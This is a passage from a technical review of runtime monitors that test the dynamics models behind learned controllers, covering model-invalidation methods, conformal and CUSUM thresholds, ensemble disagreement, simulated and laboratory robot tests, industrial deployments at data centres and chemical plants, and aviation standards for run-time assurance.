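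How much the response to an alarm disrupts operations may matter as much as any condition in the table. When an Airbus monitor detects an oscillating actuator, a healthy one next to it can take over. A grid computer discards a reading, a driver visits a garage and an airline inspects an engine. A pipeline operator has to stop the line, and explaining alarms away had its worst results on pipelines. Most process plants are closer to pipelines, because the safe response to a serious alarm often interrupts production.

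These few well-known cases cannot show how often projects with the same advantages succeed, but they make it hard to argue that model-based detection is inherently unfit for service. Airbus used a filter for one actuator, and grid operators used a model they already had. Neither needed an accurate model of everything that could go wrong.

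## How monitors test the dynamics model behind a learned controller

A policy trained by reinforcement learning comes with no proof that it will avoid accidents. Engineers can add a safety filter, a program that checks each action before the machine carries it out and substitutes a safer one if necessary. The filter predicts the effect of each action with a dynamics model, so any safety guarantee depends on the model's accuracy. If a monitor detects that the model is no longer accurate, it can hand control to a simpler, trusted fallback controller.

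### The error bound behind a safety guarantee

Suppose a warehouse robot drives towards a wall and measures its position ten times a second. According to its model, it moves 10 centimetres per step, and the engineers assume that the model is never wrong by more than 1 centimetre per step. After a stop command, the robot takes five more steps and covers at most 55 centimetres. The filter always gives the command while at least 55 centimetres remain, so the robot cannot hit the wall, whatever the learned policy does.

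The robot then reaches a slippery patch of floor, where it moves 15 centimetres per step. It now needs 75 centimetres to stop, but the filter still allows for only 55, so the robot hits the wall. The filter calculated correctly from a false bound. *Overview of Logical Foundations of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2019) emphasises that a safety proof about a model applies to the real machine only to the extent that the model is adequate.

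A monitor can rely less on a single bound by running several models at once. The filter in *LBA-CBF* (2026) keeps the candidate models whose recent prediction errors are below a tolerance and accounts for all of them when it chooses an action. Its guarantee requires at least one candidate that does not overstate how safe the true dynamics are, and a tolerance large enough to keep that candidate. A set of models for floors of 10, 12 and 14 centimetres per step would not cover the slippery patch. The paper proves that a sufficient tolerance exists, but the proof does not give its value while the robot is running.

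Equations of motion are rarely available for everything in a robot's camera images. Researchers instead train a world model, a neural network that compresses each image into a short list of numbers, the latent state, and predicts how that state will change after an action. They train the filter's estimate of danger on runs simulated by the world model. Cao and Bansal (2026), in *When World Models Lie*, warn that the world model's errors carry over into this estimate, so a model that predicts safer outcomes than actually occur can delay the intervention until it is too late. A world model usually has no proven error bound, so a monitor has to judge it by its observed errors.

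### Model invalidation

If the engineers have stated a bound, the data can contradict it. Write the model as

$$x_{k+1} = f(x_k,u_k) + w_k, \qquad y_k = g(x_k) + \eta_k, \qquad |w_k| \le W, \quad |\eta_k| \le E,$$

where $x$ is the state, $u$ the input and $y$ the measurement. The term $w$ covers modelling error and disturbances, and $\eta$ is sensor noise. Given recorded inputs $u_0,\dots,u_{N-1}$ and measurements $y_0,\dots,y_N$, the consistency set contains every combination of states, $w$ and $\eta$ that satisfies these equations and bounds. If the set is empty, no allowed noise sequence reproduces the recording, and the data invalidate the model.

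Suppose the robot's position sensor can be wrong by up to 2 centimetres. On a normal floor, the measured distance over $N$ steps must then lie between $9N-4$ and $11N+4$ centimetres. On the slippery patch, if the readings happen to be exact, the measured distance after one step is 15 centimetres, which is the most the model allows. After two steps it is 30 centimetres, which exceeds the limit of 26, so the data invalidate the model.

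This result doesn't identify what is wrong. The floor may be slippery, or the sensor may be off by more than 2 centimetres. A recording that fits the model proves even less, because the next one may not fit. In *Model Validation*, Smith and Doyle (1992) call the usual term "validation" misleading because an experiment can invalidate a model but never validate it.

Engineers could already use robust control theory to design controllers that tolerate a bounded modelling error, but the popular methods for fitting models to data attributed all of the mismatch to noise and gave no such bound. Smith and Doyle therefore looked for the smallest noise and modelling error that together would explain an experiment's results. For a large class of models, this reduces to a quadratic optimisation problem.

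Smith and Doyle also proposed running the calculation continuously to detect faults. If the modelling error needed to explain the data grows slowly, the system may be wearing out. If it jumps suddenly, something may have failed. For the two steps on the slippery patch, sensor noise can explain 4 of the 30 centimetres. The other 26 require a modelling error of 3 centimetres per step, which is three times the bound.

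Their method worked on frequency-domain data. *A Time-Domain Approach to Model Validation* (Poolla, Khargonekar and colleagues, 1994) treated the problem in discrete time, for a narrower class of modelling errors. The discrete-time form suits a monitor better because a monitor receives its measurements one at a time.

### Set-based tests and ModelPlex

Harirchi and Ozay (2016), in *Guaranteed Model-Based Fault Detection in Cyber-Physical Systems*, turned model invalidation into a fault detector for systems that switch between several linear modes, such as the heating and cooling of a building. The monitor does not know which mode is active, and the coefficients of each mode can vary within stated limits. At every time step, it does the following:

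1. It takes the last $T$ inputs and measurements.
2. It treats the states, the noise, the coefficient errors and the active mode at each step as unknowns, each with an allowed range.
3. A solver searches for values of the unknowns that satisfy all the model's equations.
4. If there are none, the monitor raises an alarm.

The choice of mode is a yes-or-no variable, so the search is a mixed-integer linear program, for which good solvers exist. Products of an unknown coefficient error and an unknown state complicate the search. Harirchi and Ozay replace each product with a single unknown, whose size cannot exceed the largest coefficient error times the size of the state, and show that this does not change the answer. The test therefore raises an alarm exactly when the data in the window contradict the model. Some earlier set-based methods enlarged the set of possible measurements to make it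 easier to compute, so they could miss a contradiction.

The window can be short if the fault is $T$-detectable, Harirchi and Ozay's term for a fault where no recording of length $T$ could come from both the healthy system and the faulty one. Suppose the robot moves between 14 and 16 centimetres per step on the slippery patch. Its measured distance over $N$ steps is then at least $14N-4$ centimetres, compared with at most $11N+4$ on a normal floor. The first number is larger from $N=3$ onwards, so four readings are always enough and the alarm comes within 0.3 seconds.

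If the patch is only slightly slippery and each step covers 11 to 13 centimetres, a run of steps of exactly 11 centimetres fits both floors, so no window is long enough to guarantee detection. Harirchi and Ozay acknowledge that only a limited class of systems and faults is $T$-detectable. Their basic guarantee also assumes that faults are permanent. *Guaranteed Fault Detection and Isolation for Switched Affine Models* (2017) extends the method to identify which fault has occurred.

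A neural network is harder to test this way than a model with a few linear modes. Solvers can handle some networks exactly, but each unit adds yes-or-no variables at every step of the window, and the search can quickly become too slow for a controller that runs ten times a second.

ModelPlex does the difficult part of the work before the machine starts. It begins with a model $\alpha$ of one control cycle, including both the controller and the physics, and a proof that repeating $\alpha$ from an acceptable starting state never leads to an unsafe one. The condition for the monitor is then that some run of $\alpha$ leads from the last state $x$ to the new state $x^+$. *Verified Runtime Validation for Partially Observable Hybrid Systems* (2018) describes how ModelPlex derives a runtime check from this condition automatically, by steps that are themselves proved correct. For the warehouse robot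 with a perfect position sensor, the check would be

$$9 \le p^+ - p \le 11,$$

where $p$ is the position in centimetres. The central theorem about ModelPlex guarantees that these checks preserve the safety that engineers proved for the model.

The 2018 paper also extends ModelPlex to cases where sensors measure the state only partly or inaccurately. With the robot's 2-centimetre sensor error, a single-step check has to allow anything from 5 to 15 centimetres, so the first step on the slippery patch passes, as it did in the invalidation test.

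ModelPlex is related to Simplex, an older scheme in which a monitor also guards the decisions of an untrusted controller. According to *Overview of Logical Foundations of Cyber-Physical Systems*, ModelPlex adds a proof that the monitor is correct, and it checks the physics as well as the controller's commands. The monitor can check a command before the robot moves, but it can check the physics only afterwards, so the fallback controller must still be able to prevent an accident from wherever the robot has ended up. ModelPlex also needs a model simple enough for a safety proof, so it is better suited to using a physical model to guard a learned policy than to checking a large learned dynamics model.

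### Thresholds from conformal prediction

Without a stated bound, a monitor can take its threshold from the learned model's errors in healthy operation. The usual method is conformal prediction. An engineer records $n$ prediction errors on a healthy system and sets the threshold at the $\lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil$-th smallest. With 999 errors and $\alpha = 1\%$, that is the 990th smallest. The next healthy error has at most a 1% chance of exceeding this threshold, whatever the distribution of the errors.

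This guarantee assumes that the old and new errors are exchangeable, meaning that shuffling them would not change their joint probabilities. Successive errors from one drive seldom satisfy this, because a rough stretch of floor affects many of them in a row. One solution is to calibrate on whole runs, as *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* (2026) does for a monitor that scores how likely a robot's current task is to fail. The threshold at each moment is the average score of successful runs at that moment plus a margin. With this threshold, at most a share $\alpha$ of new successful runs raise an alarm at any point. The runs must still be exchangeable, so the robot must keep doing similar tasks in similar conditions.

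Both guarantees limit false alarms but do not ensure detection, because healthy data do not show how large the errors become after a change. In *Guaranteeing Out-Of-Distribution Detection in Deep RL via Transition Estimation*, Prashant, Easwaran and colleagues (2025) nevertheless claim to guarantee a detection rate of $1-\delta$ using only healthy calibration data. Five neural networks each reconstruct the new state, given the previous one. The monitor raises an alarm if all five reconstruction errors reach a threshold that a share $\delta$ of healthy errors fall below.

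If $\delta$ is 5%, 95% of healthy errors exceed the threshold, and so will about 95% of the errors in a changed environment, provided they tend to be at least as large. The errors of all five networks would therefore exceed it together on at least 75% of healthy steps, which makes the guarantee nearly useless for an alarm. Prashant and colleagues accept that a high guaranteed detection rate comes with a high false-positive rate. Their tests on four simulated tasks, with 2,000 episodes each, are better evidence for the detector than the guarantee is. On a simulated moon lander with altered physics or disturbed actions, the detector scored 0.76 on a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and perfect separation scores 1.

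Other versions of conformal prediction relax the assumption that conditions stay the same. *Safety Monitoring for Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems in Out-of-Distribution Scenarios* (2025) compares two of them. Robust conformal prediction allows a shift of up to a stated statistical size, so it replaces one assumed bound with another. Adaptive conformal prediction accepts any shift, in exchange for a slightly weaker guarantee. It changes its target after every step:

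$$\alpha_{t+1} = \alpha_t + \lambda\,(\alpha - \mathrm{err}_t).$$

Here $\mathrm{err}_t$ is 1 if the latest error exceeded the threshold and 0 otherwise, and the next threshold is the $1-\alpha_{t+1}$ quantile of past errors. Each error above the threshold lowers $\alpha_t$, which tends to raise the threshold. Cao and Bansal use $\alpha = 0.2$ and $\lambda = 0.05$. With these values, the share of errors above the threshold after $T$ steps is guaranteed to be within $17/T$ of 20%, or within 1.7 percentage points after 1,000 steps.

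But the guarantee holds whether the model is good or bad. On the slippery patch, the threshold rises until about 20% of errors exceed it again, so the exceedance rate eventually stops showing that anything has changed. The size of the threshold is the useful signal. Cao and Bansal use it as a radius around the predicted latent state, search within that radius for the state their filter rates most dangerous, and judge the robot's action by that state. The filter interferes little while predictions are accurate and interferes more as they get worse.

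They also cap the radius, since very distant latent states may not correspond to anything physical. The capped guarantee is weak and again requires exchangeable runs. At the settings for their real robot, which runs at 15 steps a second, it ensures only that in 75% of ten-second runs the error exceeds the radius on at most about 56% of steps. Cao and Bansal state that their filter has no formal safety guarantee.

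### Disagreement among learned models

An ensemble is a set of models that engineers train for the same task, typically on different random samples of the same data. If $M$ models predict next states $\hat s^{(1)},\dots,\hat s^{(M)}$ with average $\bar s$, *OOD-RL-Bench* (Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew, 2026) gives their disagreement as

$$z = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} \big\|\hat s^{(m)} - \bar s\big\|^2.$$

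The models tend to disagree more where they had less training data. Unlike prediction error, this disagreement can be measured before the robot moves, so a filter can use it to reject an action in unfamiliar conditions.

However, models trained on the same normal floor can make similar predictions that are all wrong. Suppose five of them predict steps of 9.8, 9.9, 10.0, 10.1 and 10.2 centimetres. If nothing in their inputs distinguishes the slippery patch from the normal floor, they make the same predictions there. The standard deviation of their predictions is still 0.14 centimetres, although the error is now 5 centimetres.

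Cao and Bansal demonstrated this with a simulated car that had to avoid obstacles. They trained its world model on 1,500 runs on normal ground, then added a slippery zone in which the car went 1.5 times as fast. The disagreement score of an existing filter, UNISafe, hardly changed when the car entered the zone and was still below the alarm threshold when the car crashed. Mapped over the whole area, the score showed no noticeable difference between the inside and outside of the zone. But the prediction error rose sharply on entry, and Cao and Bansal's own filter steered the car away in time.

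*Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (2025), which introduces UNISafe, acknowledges that a filter trained on an imperfect model cannot be safe in every case. UNISafe has a second check, which stops the robot if uncertainty remains above a calibrated threshold even for the action the filter has chosen. In a Jenga task, uncertainty stayed low when a block changed to a colour the model could handle, and rose above the threshold when the image differed substantially from the training data. The second check also depends on disagreement, so it would not have stopped the car.

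Prediction error can be less reliable when the state is latent. The tank's level sensor didn't depend on the tank's model, but in Cao and Bansal's world model, a learned encoder infers the "measured" latent state from the image and the model's own prediction. A poor encoder could place the measured state too close to the prediction and hide part of the error.

### A 1% false-alarm rate at ten steps a second

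A monitor that runs ten tests a second runs 36,000 an hour. If a healthy system exceeds the threshold on 1% of tests, the monitor raises 360 false alarms an hour, or one every ten seconds. *Self-adapting Robotic Agents through Online Continual Reinforcement Learning with World Model Feedback* (2026) uses a stricter rule, which treats an error as a change only if it is more than three standard deviations from a rolling mean. If errors are normally distributed, that rule would still give 97 false alarms an hour at ten tests a second for each of the two quantities it monitors.

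The obvious way to reduce false alarms is to raise the threshold. One false alarm an hour requires a false-alarm probability of 1 in 36,000 per step. To set that threshold, conformal prediction needs about 36,000 healthy errors, or an hour of driving. One false alarm a month would require a month of healthy data. The bigger problem is that a higher threshold makes the monitor less sensitive. If healthy errors are independent and normally distributed, the threshold for one false alarm an hour is about 4 standard deviations, and a change that shifts the errors by one standard deviation takes 82 seconds to detect on average.

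Pooling evidence over time is much more efficient. The cumulative sum, or CUSUM, adds up standardised errors $z_t$ after subtracting a small allowance $k$:

$$S_t = \max(0,\; S_{t-1} + z_t - k).$$

The monitor raises an alarm when $S_t$ exceeds a limit $h$. In a healthy system, the allowance repeatedly returns the sum to zero. With $k = 0.5$ and $h$ about 8.6, the monitor raises roughly one false alarm an hour and detects the same one-standard-deviation change in about 1.8 seconds instead of 82. It detects a change of five standard deviations in about 0.2 seconds.

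Even a 1.8-second delay can be too long, because at 1 metre a second the warehouse robot travels 1.8 metres in that time, more than three times its filter's 55-centimetre margin. To keep the robot safe during the delay, the filter would need a larger margin from the start, which would make the robot move more slowly near walls or stay farther from them, even on a normal floor.

Pooling also relies on nearly independent errors. Suppose a monitor raises an alarm after three exceedances in a row, and 1% of steps produce an exceedance by chance. If the exceedances are independent, there is about one false alarm every 28 hours. If each has a 50% chance of leading to another on the next step, there are 45 false alarms an hour. Learned models' errors can also drift. According to *Action-Conditioned Transition Irreversibility for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), they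 typically rise late in a sequence, particularly near the end of a task or on contact with an object, and a monitor can wrongly flag this as an anomaly.

Another approach limits the probability of a false alarm over a whole episode. *Anytime-Valid Runtime Monitoring of Learned Barrier Certificates* (2026) applies it to a barrier certificate, a function that measures how far a state is from danger and must not change too fast toward danger. The monitor keeps a running measure of the evidence against this condition. In the standard form of such a test, the measure starts at 1, is not expected to grow while the condition holds, and triggers an alarm when it reaches $1/\alpha$. The probability of a false alarm is then at most $\alpha$, however long the episode lasts.

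With $\alpha = 1\%$ and hour-long episodes, at most one healthy episode in 100 has a false alarm, whereas before there were 360 false alarms every hour. The drawback is again delay. If evidence grows by 5% a step after a change, it takes 95 steps, or 9.5 seconds, to reach the alarm threshold of 100. This monitor also checks the safety condition rather than the dynamics model, so it may not raise an alarm when the dynamics change without making the system less safe.

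### Tests on a simulated moon lander

Mittag and colleagues compared eight detectors on the simulated moon lander. They used 30 healthy episodes for calibration and 20 test episodes for each of nine faults. The faults included noisy or delayed readings, a stuck engine command, and changes in how far the lander moves per step. Each fault began at step 166 of 500. The table shows results for six of the detectors, averaged over all nine faults. The ranking score is the probability that a detector rates a faulty step as more abnormal than a healthy step at the same point in an episode, so guessing gives 0.5.

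| Detector | Ranking score | Healthy steps flagged when it catches 95% of faulty steps | Average delay in steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction error of an ensemble | 0.874 | 38% | 272 |
| Time-series features | 0.839 | 38% | 49 |
| Ensemble disagreement | 0.720 | 64% | 132 |
| Autoencoder | 0.705 | 67% | 130 |
| Distance from the average state | 0.649 | 74% | 109 |
| CUSUM | 0.495 | 81% | 146 |

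Prediction error ranked best, including for all three changes in movement per step. It was much better than ensemble disagreement, which supports Cao and Bansal's result with the car. But its alarms came very late, and a delay of 334 steps means there was no alarm. Mittag and colleagues set its threshold at the largest error in healthy validation data but used a high percentile for most other detectors, so the delays reflect different thresholds as well as different methods.

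The prediction-error detector caught a large change in the lander's movement much more reliably than a small one. When the lander moved 2.2 times as far per step as normal, the detector had a ranking score of 0.927, and catching 95% of faulty steps meant flagging 17% of healthy ones. When the lander moved only 15% further than normal, the score fell to 0.608 and the share of healthy steps flagged rose to 70%. At ten steps a second, even 17% would be about 6,000 false alarms an hour without pooling.

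Drift probably explains CUSUM's poor result, which seems to contradict the case for pooling. When Mittag and colleagues ran the detectors on healthy episodes, most of them, including CUSUM, gave late steps higher anomaly scores than early ones. CUSUM adds up deviations from a fixed healthy average, so it accumulates this drift along with any evidence of a fault.

The second-best detector used summary statistics of recent data, such as averages and trends, and needed no dynamics model. Aljaafari, Torr and colleagues (2025) got a similar result in *DEEDEE* with just two statistics, an episode's average and its similarity to the training data. Their detector matched or beat more elaborate ones on standard simulated tests with about 600 times less computing. A learned dynamics model is therefore not always worth building for detection alone, although a controller that already uses one can calculate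 the model's prediction error with little extra computing.

### Tests on a simulated walker and a robot arm

Yang's *Changepoint-Aware World Models* (2026) dealt with drift by comparing each error with the average of recent ones. Yang tested this on a simulated walking robot whose world model was still learning. Every 100 frames, he standardised the model's prediction loss against the previous 100 values and fed it to a CUSUM with $k = 0.5$ and $h = 8$. In all three runs, the alarm came 200 to 1,000 frames after gravity doubled, with no false alarms before that.

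This is a good result for a large, sudden change, but three runs that all started from the same trained agent give little evidence about the false-alarm rate. Each had about 40,000 frames before the change, or 340 tested values after the detector's warm-up. With no false alarms in about 1,000 values across the three runs, the true rate could be as high as one in 340. The moving average also absorbs slow changes, so this monitor could miss gradual wear. Yang leaves gradual drift to future work, and when he halved the motors' strength, he triggered the response himself instead of waiting for the detector.

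After the alarm, the agent discarded most of its old training data. This helped it recover when gravity doubled, but did harm in a test with gravity only 1.5 times normal. In that test, an agent that kept its old data returned to a score of about 900, while one that discarded most of it levelled off at about 716. So even a correct alarm can make matters worse if the automatic response is too drastic for the size of the change.

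Cao and Bansal then tested their filter on a robot arm, first in simulation. The arm had to put a globe on a shelf without knocking over a vase. When they changed the world model's time step or delayed its images, UNISafe had the fewest failures, but its disagreement score repeatedly crossed the threshold and the robot often stalled. The same kind of signal had missed the slippery zone, but here it was too sensitive. Cao and Bansal's filter completed more tasks than UNISafe and had far fewer failures than the other two filters tested.

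A real robot arm had to throw a tomato from a dustpan into a bin. Four filters were each tested on replays of 20 successful and 20 failed throws in each of three conditions, for a total of 480 runs. When the arm jerked the tomato out of the pan, both UNISafe and the new filter prevented many of the failures. When the world model received images ten steps old, a delay of two-thirds of a second, the best of the other filters rescued only half as many throws as the new one. UNISafe's disagreement score stayed below its threshold in the example shown, probably because old images still look like training data.

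The new filter took about 40 milliseconds per step, compared with 17 to 18 for the others, but still fit within the arm's 67-millisecond control cycle. The replays followed recorded motions, so they did not test whether a filter would make the real arm stall, as UNISafe did in simulation. They also measured how many throws each filter rescued or spoiled, which depends on the fallback action as well as on how soon the monitor detected the error.

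## How far the industrial record applies to learned controllers

Those monitors were tested on simulated machines and one laboratory robot. But companies already use learned controllers in data centres, commercial buildings and chemical plants, and several have published accounts of how they keep them safe. These companies rely on fixed limits, operators who can switch the controller off, and an older controller that takes over. None of the accounts describes an alarm based on the difference between a dynamics model's predictions and the measurements.

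### Cooling systems at Google and in two commercial buildings

By 2018, Google had given a learned system direct control of the cooling in several data centres. Every five minutes, neural networks predict how possible actions would affect temperature and energy use, and the system chooses an efficient action within its safety limits. *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (Gamble and Gao, 2018) reports energy savings of about 30% and lists eight safeguards. The system discards actions when it has little confidence in them. Both the cloud software and the local control system check the chosen action against fixed limits. If the system breaks a safety constraint, it automatically switches to a neutral state, and operators can return to the on-site rules at any time.

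Of the eight listed safeguards, the confidence estimate comes closest to testing the model, but it concerns predictions about the future. None of the eight checks whether earlier predictions came true.

*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) does not count this system as confirmed reinforcement learning because it may be a form of predictive control. The distinction matters little here, since either way the predictions come from networks trained on data.

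A later project by DeepMind, Google and the building-management company Trane is better documented. Luo, Paduraru and colleagues (2022), in *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning*, describe three-month trials at a university and at a building with shops, flats and a clinic. The controller, BCOOLER, used 9% and 13% less energy than Trane's rule-based controller. Ten neural networks predict the effect of each candidate action on energy use and on 24 constrained quantities, such as the highest water temperature over the next 15 minutes. An action remains available only if

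$$\mu + \alpha\sigma \le u,$$

where $\mu$ is the average prediction, $\sigma$ the standard deviation across the networks and $u$ the limit. BCOOLER used $\alpha = 1$. If the limit is 45°F and the average prediction is 44.5°F, the action passes when $\sigma$ is 0.3 and fails when it is 0.7.

The rule-based controller takes over if BCOOLER breaks a constraint by more than the tolerated amount, or if no action passes. Someone at Trane then has to flip a switch before BCOOLER can resume. Luo and colleagues acknowledge that the filter keeps the building within its limits only if the prediction model is correct. Their software detected many sensor problems, but they found others only by watching the controller closely or after it had lost control of the plant.

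The engineers tested the model before deployment because an early version had a serious defect. The rule-based controller had nearly always made the same choices, so the networks could predict its data well without using the actions. The average prediction error looked fine, but the model was useless for choosing between actions. The engineers then wrote a few dozen checks from their knowledge of cooling systems. One was that running too many chillers at low load should raise the predicted energy use. The combined score on these checks became the main criterion for deploying a new model.

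A plant that repeats its routine is a problem for any monitor that relies on prediction error, because the residual can stay near zero even if the model has learned nothing about the controller's actions.

### Yokogawa's chemical plants and Meta's data centres

At ENEOS Materials' plant in Yokkaichi, Japan, operators used to adjust two valves on a distillation column about every 15 minutes. A reinforcement-learning controller from Yokogawa, a maker of control systems, ran the column for 35 days in early 2022. Yokogawa (2023) announced the controller's formal adoption. By 2026 it had been in service for more than four years, according to *How ENEOS put reinforcement learning in control of a chemical plant*, a Control Global article that Yokogawa sponsored.

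Engineers trained the controller on a simulator built from plant data. For six months, operators reviewed its recommendations and manually entered the ones they accepted. The controller now acts directly, but within rule-based limits. The plant's alarms and interlocks remain active, and operators can stop the controller and return to conventional control.

In Yokogawa's *"A world's first" is now routine*, a member of the plant's staff recalls that operators phoned him several times during the 35-day trial to ask whether they could stop the controller. They were nervous because it moved the valves in ways they had not thought of. The trial finished without a manual takeover, so the operators' calls were a kind of false alarm.

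The evidence that the controller tolerates changes in the plant is not entirely clear. Yokogawa says that the same model could remain in use after modifications during a maintenance shutdown. But it also says in its case study that a new, more stable version began operating in April 2022, after a scheduled shutdown. The old model may well have worked on the modified plant, but the stable year that followed would mostly be evidence about the new version.

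Yokogawa (2025) has since installed several learned controllers at Aramco's Fadhili gas plant in Saudi Arabia to control acid gas removal. It reports 10% to 15% lower use of steam and amine, the chemical that absorbs the gas, though the detailed evaluation was still under way. The controllers work through the plant's existing control system to use its safety functions.

Meta has used reinforcement learning since 2021 to set the airflow in some of its data centres. The main protection in Meta's *Simulator-based reinforcement learning for data center cooling optimization* (2024) is to train the controller offline on a physics-based simulator, so that it does not experiment on real servers. In one pilot region, fans used 20% less energy and temperatures stayed within specification.

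| Deployment | Fixed limits | Operator override | Fallback controller | Model checked against measurements in service |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google data centres | Yes | Yes | On-site rules | Not described |
| Two buildings with BCOOLER | Yes | Yes | Rule-based controller | Not described |
| ENEOS column | Yes | Yes | Conventional control | Not described |
| Fadhili gas plant | Existing safety functions | Not described | Not described | Not described |
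| Meta data centres | In the simulator | Not described | Not described | Not described |

Every account in the table comes from a developer, a vendor or a customer, and companies often keep details of their control systems private. An engineer at any of these sites may regularly compare predictions with measurements without the account mentioning it. But Gamble and Gao wanted to show how carefully Google had protected its data centres, so they would have had little reason to leave an alarm based on that comparison off their list.

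### How organisations monitor machine learning in general

Surveys of machine-learning practitioners cover far more organisations, but few of the systems are controllers. *Naming the Pain in Machine Learning-Enabled Systems Engineering* (2024) estimates that organisations monitor about 39% of their models in production. The most common answer, from about a third of respondents, was less than 20%, while about a fifth put the share above 80%.

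*ML-Enabled Systems Model Deployment and Monitoring* (2024) draws on a survey of 188 practitioners. Their main problems were having to build their own monitoring tools, difficulty choosing suitable metrics, and lack of experience. The two papers may share respondents, so they should not count as independent confirmation of each other.

*Understanding Practitioners' Perspectives on Monitoring Machine Learning Systems* (Naveed, Grundy and colleagues, 2025) reports a much higher figure, with 77% of 91 respondents saying they monitored systems in production. The results are compatible, because a person who monitors one model in five counts as a "yes" here but as 20% in the other survey. Neither figure is representative of industry. Naveed and colleagues recruited through social media and a paid survey platform, and 35% of their respondents lived in Pakistan. Reinforcement learning made up only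 10% of the techniques respondents had experience with.

The respondents' complaints resemble those from process plants. About 31 people described difficulties with monitoring. The largest group of answers, 40%, concerned extra work and cost, including alert fatigue from false alarms. Another 31% concerned setting up the monitors, including choosing thresholds, though simple thresholds were among the most common methods.

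Only 16% of respondents said it took less than a day to identify and fix a problem. A delay of a day or more may be acceptable for a system that recommends films, but a cooling controller makes 288 decisions a day, so it needs a fallback that works before anyone has found the cause.

The literature on monitoring machine learning systems has the same gap between trials and service that Zolghadri described in aerospace. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production* (Naveed, Pasquini and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 94 academic and industry sources, of which 78 presented a monitoring method or tool. Of those 78, 45 had no formal evaluation, 24 had only offline or controlled tests, and nine evaluated the monitor in live production.

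### What aviation standards require

In aviation, a runtime monitor can help a learned controller gain approval. ASTM's *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (F3269, 2021) offers run-time assurance as an alternative to proving during design that a complex function is safe. With this approach, a monitor detects unsafe behaviour and switches to a safe alternative. Collins Aerospace's *Run Time Assurance Architecture for Learning Enabled Systems* (2020), which discusses the 2017 edition of F3269, accepts that the learned component may behave unexpectedly, but requires the surrounding architecture to prevent that behaviour from affecting safety.

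One reason aerospace companies gave for avoiding observers was that a new fault monitor was an extra item to certify on an aircraft that already met its safety requirements. If the aircraft has a learned controller, a monitor may instead be the manufacturer's only practical way to show that the aircraft is safe.

But the F3269 standard moves the burden of proof to the monitor. According to the AI Standards Hub's entry for it, the run-time assurance components must meet the design assurance level set by a safety assessment. A rule that takes over below a certain altitude is much easier to assure than a dynamics model, such as a neural network that predicts the aircraft's next state. The standard could therefore lead to many more monitors but few tests of the dynamics model.

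F3269 is a standard practice from an industry committee, not a legal duty, although Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues, who have explained its revision, include employees of the FAA and Boeing.

In 2024, EASA published guidance on machine learning for systems that assist or work with people. Under this guidance, applicants should monitor whether inputs stay within the design conditions and whether outputs stay within performance limits. An input check could miss the slippery patch of floor for the same reason that ensemble disagreement did.

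### Cheaper models, but the same work on alarms

All five deployments had a predictive model or simulator before anyone needed a monitor. At BCOOLER's sites, an engineer could have compared the predicted highest water temperature with the measured one 15 minutes later, with almost no extra work. Building a model should therefore be a smaller obstacle than it was for chemical plants. The exception is a controller trained without any dynamics model, because someone would have to build one specially for this kind of monitor.

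Handling the alarms would have taken more work. With 24 constrained quantities and a prediction every five minutes, BCOOLER made 6,912 testable predictions a day. A 1% false-alarm rate would give 69 false alarms a day, nearly half of what EEMUA allows one operator. At 0.1% there would be about seven, which a building manager might accept if someone else investigated them.

Learning from data also took a lot of manual work. Luo and colleagues did not have to build a physical model of each building, which they count as an advantage of reinforcement learning. But they had to choose 50 useful measurements out of 176, clean the data, and work out 83 constraints with Trane and the building managers, who had never had to state their requirements so precisely. The second site's data took less time to check because the team had a list of problems from the first.

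Cheap access to a model has not been enough in the past, as process engineers' state estimators show.

### When the modelling error is the fault

An operator looking for leaks regards an alarm caused by a wrong model coefficient as false. But when a safety filter relies on a bound on the model's error, an alarm that the error has exceeded the bound is correct, whether the cause is a slippery floor or a badly trained network.

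A monitor of a learned controller's dynamics model can raise an alarm without first determining whether the plant has changed or the model is wrong. This is the biggest difference from industrial fault detection, and it favours learned controllers. Engineers still have to find out which it was afterwards, to decide whether to repair the machine or retrain the network.

The monitor will still raise unwanted alarms, because many model errors are harmless. Suppose the warehouse robot moves 11.2 centimetres per step on a floor where the model allows at most 11. It then needs up to 56 centimetres to stop instead of 55. This error matters only close to a wall, so stopping the robot in the middle of an empty hall would be unnecessary. The monitor should take into account how much the error affects the next decision, which makes it more complicated than a threshold on the residual.

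A learned model's error also varies with operating conditions. For example, a cooling plant might run two pumps in 99% of its recordings and three in the rest, with the third pump drawing 30 kilowatts. A model that ignores the number of pumps would have an average error of only 0.3 kilowatts, but its error would be 30 kilowatts the first time the controller started the third pump.

BCOOLER deliberately tried promising but uncertain actions 5% of the time, or about 14 times a day, to gather new data. If these actions often set off alarms that returned control to the old controller, BCOOLER would collect less of the data it needed to correct its model, even if the alarms had correctly detected errors in that model.

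### Shared sensors and shared data

A learned controller can depend closely on the faults of its sensors, as BCOOLER did. One chiller's temperature sensor read 2°F higher than the sensor on the main supply pipe, so the controller learned to set that chiller to 47°F to get 45°F in the pipe, which was the limit.

Suppose a technician then corrects the chiller's sensor. The same setting now gives 47°F in the pipe, so routine maintenance has made the model wrong by 2 degrees. A residual would reveal the error, but so would the existing limit alarm, probably just as quickly.

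A slow drift in the main sensor is more dangerous. If the sensor drifts until it reads 2 degrees low, it shows 45°F when the water is at 47°F, and the limit alarm doesn't go off. Daily retraining gradually fits the model to the faulty readings, so the residual stays small too. The fallback controller has the same problem if it uses the same sensor. *Physical AI* (2026) warns that, in robots generally, a shared failure of sensing, models or timing can defeat both the check on an action and the fallback.

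*Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026) found a related weakness in a test on vision-based aircraft landing. Monitors tied closely to the vision model performed well on normal images but poorly on corrupted ones, which disturbed the monitors as well as the model. Adding other kinds of monitor improved safety, but the resulting false alarms made the system less available. The test concerned perception rather than dynamics, so it supports the worry about shared weaknesses only by analogy.

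A separate physical model with its own sensors would avoid much of this dependence, but it would also bring back the modelling work that the learned model was supposed to remove.

### Retraining and calibration

Plants had to recalibrate a monitor after a retrofit or a change of raw material. BCOOLER retrained its networks every day. Each new version has different errors, so a threshold calculated for one version may be wrong for the next.

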